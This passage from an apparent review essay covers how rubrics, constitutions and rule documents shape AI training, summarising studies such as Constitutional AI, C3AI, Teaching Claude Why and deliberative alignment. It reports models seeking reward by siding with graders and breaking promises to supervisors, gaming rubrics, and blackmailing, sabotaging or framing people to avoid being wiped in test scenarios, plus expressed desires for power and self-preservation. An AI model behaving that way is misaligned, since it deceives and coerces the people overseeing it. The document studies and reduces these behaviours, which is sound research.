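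When a model only described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer, accuracy fell to 71.7%, probably because some of the faults were imaginary and the repairs penalized good answers. Models trained with the fully repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons, often by about a point. This modest gain held even when the scoring corrected for length and formatting, which are common ways to impress a judge.

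### Learning what the grader wants

Scoring could also teach a model a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, whatever its users or developers want. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one whose goal is to help, as long as the grader rewards help.

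Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what a model believes. They fine-tuned one copy on invented articles and papers in which graders reward one style of code while users prefer another. A second copy read the reverse. If f is the first style, then:

grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the opposite

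In each case the other party's preference is the opposite of the grader's, so a positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The researchers applied the test to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict was between two other parties, the gap changed comparatively little.

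The researchers also tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
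| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So the later model could look very honest or very dishonest depending on what it predicted would be rewarded. The evidence comes from one family of models, and the graders in the invented documents were not applying rubrics. But a model in rubric training also has to infer what earns points, and hiding the criteria doesn't remove the incentive to guess them. Gaming a rubric doesn't prove that a model is seeking reward, because it may add "consult a professional" to every answer out of habit, without predicting anything about a grader.

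### Whether the wording matters

None of the studies covered here compares descriptive and prescriptive criteria that have the same content. Fan and Yoon come closest, in an example that contrasts "considers the patient's location" with "asks for the patient's location". A remark about regional differences earns no credit under the second wording, but that is because the second wording changes what the answer must contain.

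A fair comparison would use pairs such as "The answer tells the patient when to take the next dose" and "Tell the patient when to take the next dose". In ordinary rubric training, the model receives rewards but doesn't read the rubric, so the wording can affect what it learns only by changing the judge's verdicts. The wording could affect the model directly only in training that lets it read the rubric.

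## Constitutions: rules, reasons and descriptions of character

A rubric usually covers one question or one kind of task. A constitution sets out the principles and character that a developer wants a model to have in everything it does. Its authors can make the same point in several ways. On summaries of medical trials, for example, it might contain any of these sentences:

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
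| A rule | "Whenever you summarize a trial, state how many people dropped out of each group." |
| A reason | "A doctor may choose a treatment from your summary, and missing patients can make a drug look better than it is." |
| A description of character | "The model cares whether its readers end up with a true picture of the evidence." |

A constitution's rules, reasons and descriptions of character all exist before the model has written anything, so none of them is feedback on an attempt. Developers can turn them into feedback by having a model judge particular answers against them. They can also train a model on the text itself.

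### How Constitutional AI works

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced the first version of this approach in 2022. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to make a model less harmful without paying people to label harmful answers. They started with a model that had learned to be helpful but not to turn down harmful requests. One of their examples goes like this:

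1. A user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. A fixed request tells the model to identify ways in which its answer is harmful, unethical or illegal. The model writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law.
3. Another fixed request tells the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new answer advises against the hacking and mentions the legal risk.
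4. The training program pairs the new answer with the original question and fine-tunes a model on the pair.

The two fixed requests together form one principle. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 such principles, picked one at random for each revision, and revised the answers to about 183,000 prompts four times each. They mixed in ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

Reinforcement learning came next. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chose the better one according to a principle picked at random. Anthropic used these choices, together with people's choices about helpfulness, to train a reward model, which it calls a preference model, and used that model's scores as the reward. One of the principles asked which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give, so even this early constitution relied partly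 on a description of character.

Human raters found the finished models less harmful than models trained on human labels. The finished models also rarely dodged a question and usually explained their objections, though the raters had instructions to prefer explanations to evasions. With too much training, the models became harsh or told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" whatever the question, which resembles the way models game a rubric.

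### Revising with and without a critique

The critique in step 2 describes a fault and gives a reason, while the request in step 3 is an instruction. Bai and colleagues tested whether the critique was necessary by having models of several sizes revise harmful answers with and without first writing a critique. Both versions included the instruction to remove harmful content, so the test measured what describing the fault adds to a general instruction.

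A preference model trained on people's judgments scored the revisions. Small models wrote less harmful revisions when they critiqued the response first. For large models (up to 52 billion parameters), the critique made no noticeable difference, although scores were always slightly higher with it. Perhaps small models need to spell out the fault before rewriting, while large ones can find it as they rewrite.

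The accuracy of the critiques may not have mattered much, though. The researchers found that many of the largest model's critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. They kept the critiques mainly because these might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. The test also measured only the quality of the revisions. To find out whether critiques affect retention or transfer, the researchers would have had to train one model on revisions made with critiques and another on revisions made without them, then compare the two with no critique in the prompt.

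### One broad principle or many specific ones

The number of principles did not significantly affect how harmless the revisions were, so a single principle might be enough. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried to replace a specific list with the single principle that a model should do what is best for humanity.

The specific list targeted five things a model might express: a desire for power, a desire for self-preservation, a desire to copy itself, a taste for risk, and insistence on an identity of its own. The researchers wrote four principles against each. They phrased the broad idea in nine ways, and in one they asked what someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

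Their cleanest comparison kept the questions and pairs of answers the same and changed only the principles a judge model used to choose between the answers. They trained one preference model on each set of choices and tested both on nine collections of questions, where each question had a harmless and a risky answer. At 175 billion parameters, the model trained with the broad principle did nearly as well as the one trained with the specific principles on some collections and slightly worse on average. It did worst on questions about an AI's identity, where it favoured the harmless answer about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that an AI's claims about its identity are less closely tied to the good of humanity.

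Preference models with 52 billion parameters or fewer did much worse at detecting these traits, and the broad principle seemed to work only at the largest size. The small models were never given the principle. They were trained only on the choices of the judge that applied it, which had 175 billion parameters in every case, and they apparently failed to learn what those choices had in common.

The broad principle also transferred to more ordinary harms. Kundu and colleagues trained another preference model on judgments of a more varied set of about 98,000 questions. It was better than a model trained on human feedback at picking the answer that people considered less harmful, although its training had not targeted that kind of harm. They then used it, along with some human judgments of helpfulness, in reinforcement learning. The resulting model was nearly as harmless as one trained with the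 original Constitutional AI principles, and its answers expressed less desire for power. Without the judgments of helpfulness, the model began giving evasive answers after about 250 steps.

These tests all measured what models say about power and survival, not what they do. The researchers also raise a more basic objection themselves, which is that a principle like "do what's best for humanity" leaves its interpretation to the model, and the interpretation will vary with the language, culture and period of the text the model learned from. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares these methods with legal interpretation, adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before people start using the model. Specific principles give the developer finer control over particular harms, and Kundu and colleagues conclude that both general and specific principles are useful.

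### Positive rules, prohibitions and traits

Principles of the same breadth can still differ in wording. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gathered 185 principles from earlier constitutions, public consultations and psychology. They sorted them by hand as positive ("most helpful") or negative ("least aggressive"), and as describing a lasting trait ("most reliable") or a behaviour ("avoids giving advice"). A small model, Llama-3-8B, then used each principle to choose between two answers in 1,800 conversations, and the researchers checked whether it chose the answer that people had preferred.

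The principles agreed with people 57.8% of the time on average, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The odds of agreement were 27% higher for positive principles than for negative ones, and 5% lower for principles about traits than for those about behaviours. Odds are the ratio of agreements to disagreements, so the differences in percentage points are smaller. If a negative principle agreed with people 55% of the time, 27% higher odds would raise that to about 61%. The difference between traits and behaviours is only about one percentage point.

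Training produced a different pattern. The researchers fine-tuned a model on choices made under 58 of Anthropic's principles, then had Llama-3-8B judge whether its answers fitted each principle better than the original model's. Eight of the ten principles the trained model followed best were negative, and eight of the ten it followed worst were positive. The trained model won 62.7% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and 24.7% on putting humanity first. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow concrete prohibitions more easily than abstract aims.

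These results are weak evidence about the effect of wording, however, because the positive and negative principles also differed in content. For instance, the principles against giving medical and financial advice were among those that agreed least with people's choices, and they could not be worded positively without changing what counts as a good answer. The training conversations were all about harmful requests, which offer more practice at avoiding things than at doing good. The judge was the same small model that had agreed with people only slightly more often than chance. Across all 58 principles, the trained model won 45.5% of comparisons, so by this measure it had become slightly worse at following its constitution.

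A shorter constitution did about as well as the long one. The researchers kept 15 of the 58 principles, chosen to overlap as little as possible. The model trained on these scored 0.68 at resisting jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into a harmful answer), compared with 0.58 for the model trained on the full list and 0.45 before training. It was very slightly worse than the full-list model at refusing openly harmful requests.

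### Correct actions, with and without reasons

These studies changed the principles but not the explanations a model learns to give. Anthropic turned to the explanations after 2025 tests in which its Claude 4 models, like those of other companies, sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI agent reads a company's emails and learns that the employee who is about to wipe the agent is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

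*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used three such scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time on average. Fine-tuning the model on responses that resisted the temptation in about 10,000 similar scenarios lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting responses by the scores of Anthropic's usual preference model worked even less well.

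To get better training responses, the researchers then added text to the model's prompt, such as a statement that it is deeply committed to honesty or leaves important decisions to humans. They removed this text before training. In the new responses, the model still resisted temptation, but it also discussed the ethics of the choice. In one scenario, an AI could falsify data to avoid losing an unfair comparison with a rival system. It reasoned that this would be deceptive and against the rules, and planned to object openly to the comparison instead. Training on these responses cut the rate to about 3%.

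The dataset that worked best for its size consisted of conversations in which Claude is in no danger itself and advises a user who faces a dilemma. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act more freely, because attacks now move faster than people can approve a response. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks what went wrong when an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests automating the steps that are easy to reverse while people approve the riskier ones.

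| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None of the following | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct actions and ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, more of it | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewrite | – | 19% |

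In the last step of producing the advice, a fresh copy of Claude read each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better. Skipping an earlier step that made the users' questions more realistic raised the rate only to 2%, within the margin of error.

The advice result is a clear case of transfer, since the model learned from advising people in conversation and improved at acting on its own with software tools. It also did best on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on test-like scenarios had not reduced misbehaviour on such assessments. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its released models, where Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

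### Learning the constitution from documents

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that a model in an unfamiliar dilemma falls back on text about AI in its training data, including science fiction in which the AI turns against its makers. Sonnet 4 did behave worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They therefore generated new text and trained models on it, then trained them briefly on ordinary conversations.

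Some of these documents stated the content of the constitution in different ways:

| Wording | What it states |
|---|---|
| Anthropic wants Claude to be like this | The developer's aim, which is close to a prescription |
| Claude tends to be like this | A description of behaviour |
| Claude prefers to do this | A description of character |

For each set of documents, the researchers also made a chat version, in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant replies with the same information. Models trained on any of the document sets remembered the constitution better and invented less about it than models trained on the chat versions, but they did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values. The result is therefore more about format than the choice between prescription and description. The researchers' explanation is that models acquire most of their knowledge from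 documents, whereas a chat could teach a model that the assistant makes up answers on the subject.

The most effective documents either imitated ordinary web text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, or discussed the constitution openly, as a student might in a report on their country's constitution. Some criticized it. Kutasov and colleagues believe these documents worked because the model could explore the constitution through discussion "rather than treating it as a prescriptive document". They also credit the variety of formats. The two explanations are hard to separate, because a discussion in fifty formats differs from a list of rules in many ways besides being less prescriptive.

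Fiction about admirable AIs also helped. The stories could describe a character's reasons as well as its actions, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations that didn't involve blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories that modelled good mental health, such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, reduced the rate of blackmail and other harmful actions by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers aren't sure that the psychological theme was necessary, since any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have had the same effect.

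Training on a large collection of documents with an emphasis on positive stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than 22% because this test covered only blackmail and used models at an earlier stage of training. Adding more documents kept helping up to about 350 million tokens. The advantage also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which many changes to a model's behaviour might not.

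The models that remembered the constitution best also tended to give better answers to open-ended questions and to blackmail less, so they had done more than memorize it. But their learning was incomplete, because models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Were the reasons responsible?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour, and that doing both works best. This has good support as practical advice. The difference between 15% and 3% is large, and the amount of data can't explain it, because a partial repeat with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset gave similar results.

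The result is weaker evidence that the reasons made the difference. Besides asking for explanations, the extra text in the prompt told the model to be transparent, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans, all of which favour the right choice in a test about resisting shutdown. The responses may have taught the model those attitudes, and the reasoning may have been just one sign of them.

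The final rewrite of the advice supports the same conclusion. Before that step, the answers already came from a model instructed to respond in line with the constitution, and presumably most of them gave reasons, but training on them left the rate at 19%. If advice with reasons can achieve so little, its quality or its agreement with the constitution must matter a great deal. Variety also matters, even without reasons. In another experiment, the researchers added descriptions of software tools and more varied prompts to the conversations used for reinforcement learning. The tools were never useful, but the models improved faster on the test scenarios.

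A direct test would vary the reasons while keeping the scenarios and actions the same. One model could train on the full responses, a second on the same responses with the reasons deleted, and a third with the reasons replaced by irrelevant ones of the same length.

None of this shows that descriptive feedback is better than prescriptive feedback. "I won't falsify the data, because that would deceive the people who rely on it" combines a decision with a reason, and advice to a user is largely prescriptive. The documents describe Claude's character, not anything the model did in a particular attempt. The review in the final rewrite is the closest thing to feedback, but the model was trained only on the rewritten answer.

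Anthropic also trained the models, designed the tests and reported the results. But the base models predate the published version of the original blackmail tests, so their training data could not have included it. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that a score of zero on their tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere, and that the methods may work differently at other companies.

### The case for explicit rules

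A rule has advantages that don't depend on how well a model learns from it. Anyone can easily check whether a summary says how many people dropped out of each group, but careful readers might disagree about whether it gives "a true picture". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar argument for the company's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave. Written rules let users tell whether a surprising answer is intended or a mistake, and they let people debate and change the rules. A model told only to be helpful and safe has to decide everything else itself.

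The Spec separates hard rules, which are mostly prohibitions, from defaults. Users can override defaults, such as the one against abuse if they want to be mocked, but they can't override hard rules, such as the one against helping to build a bomb. The Spec also settles conflicts that a general value like "be honest" leaves open, such as whether a model may tell a white lie to be kind.

Some rules only make up for a model's limits. OpenAI once told models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, and dropped that requirement when models learned to do it through reinforcement learning. Other rules remain useful for a capable model because it rarely knows a user's full situation. OpenAI also says it writes the Spec mainly for people, not models. A developer could therefore publish precise rules, test its models against them, and still train the models on something richer.

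Good evidence that models can learn from the text of rules comes from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which describes how the company trained its o-series reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Put the relevant safety rules in its prompt, and have it reason about a request and answer. A judge model that can read the rules filters the results.
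3. Remove the rules from the prompt, and fine-tune the model on its reasoning and answers.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using a judge that can read the rules to score the answers.

In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the training data, but the model never trains on their wording. The reasoning in step 2 of deliberative alignment cites the rules, so the model learns both what they are and how to apply them. In one example, a user asks in a simple letter code for a way to take payments that the police can't trace. The o1 model decodes the message, restates in its reasoning the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

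OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time, and refused fewer harmless requests. It also says the training generalized well to unfamiliar situations. But o1 reasons before it answers and GPT-4o doesn't, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the rules and how much from the reasoning.

Outside tests have had mixed results. *STAIR* (2025) tried to reproduce the method on open reasoning models, using 25,000 safety-related prompts and policies written largely by another OpenAI model. The trained models refused more of the plainly harmful requests but remained vulnerable to jailbreaks. The attempt left out reinforcement learning and used weaker models, either of which could explain the difference. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* found that training models simply to refuse led them to rely on superficial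 cues, while training them to reason from guidelines made them more resistant to unfamiliar attacks.

These results support teaching rules together with the reasoning that applies them, which is fairly close to what Anthropic found. They do not show that a rule taught alone generalizes well. OpenAI warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, and that deliberative alignment doesn't fully solve this.

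### The Model Spec turns towards judgment

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. A model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

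Rules remain an important part of the Model Spec. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the document keeps firm safety boundaries and has an updated order of priority for conflicting instructions. A new part covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what someone wants. OpenAI has removed much of the detailed guidance on style, which fits its earlier view that capable models need fewer such rules.

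According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. OpenAI is exploring training methods meant to teach models why the principles matter, which would bring its approach closer to Anthropic's.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that several considerations already point to, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. For trial summaries, an example in which a user asks the model to invent a dropout rate would teach very little. It would be more useful if the user wanted the result in one sentence, with room for either the improvement rates or the dropouts but not both.
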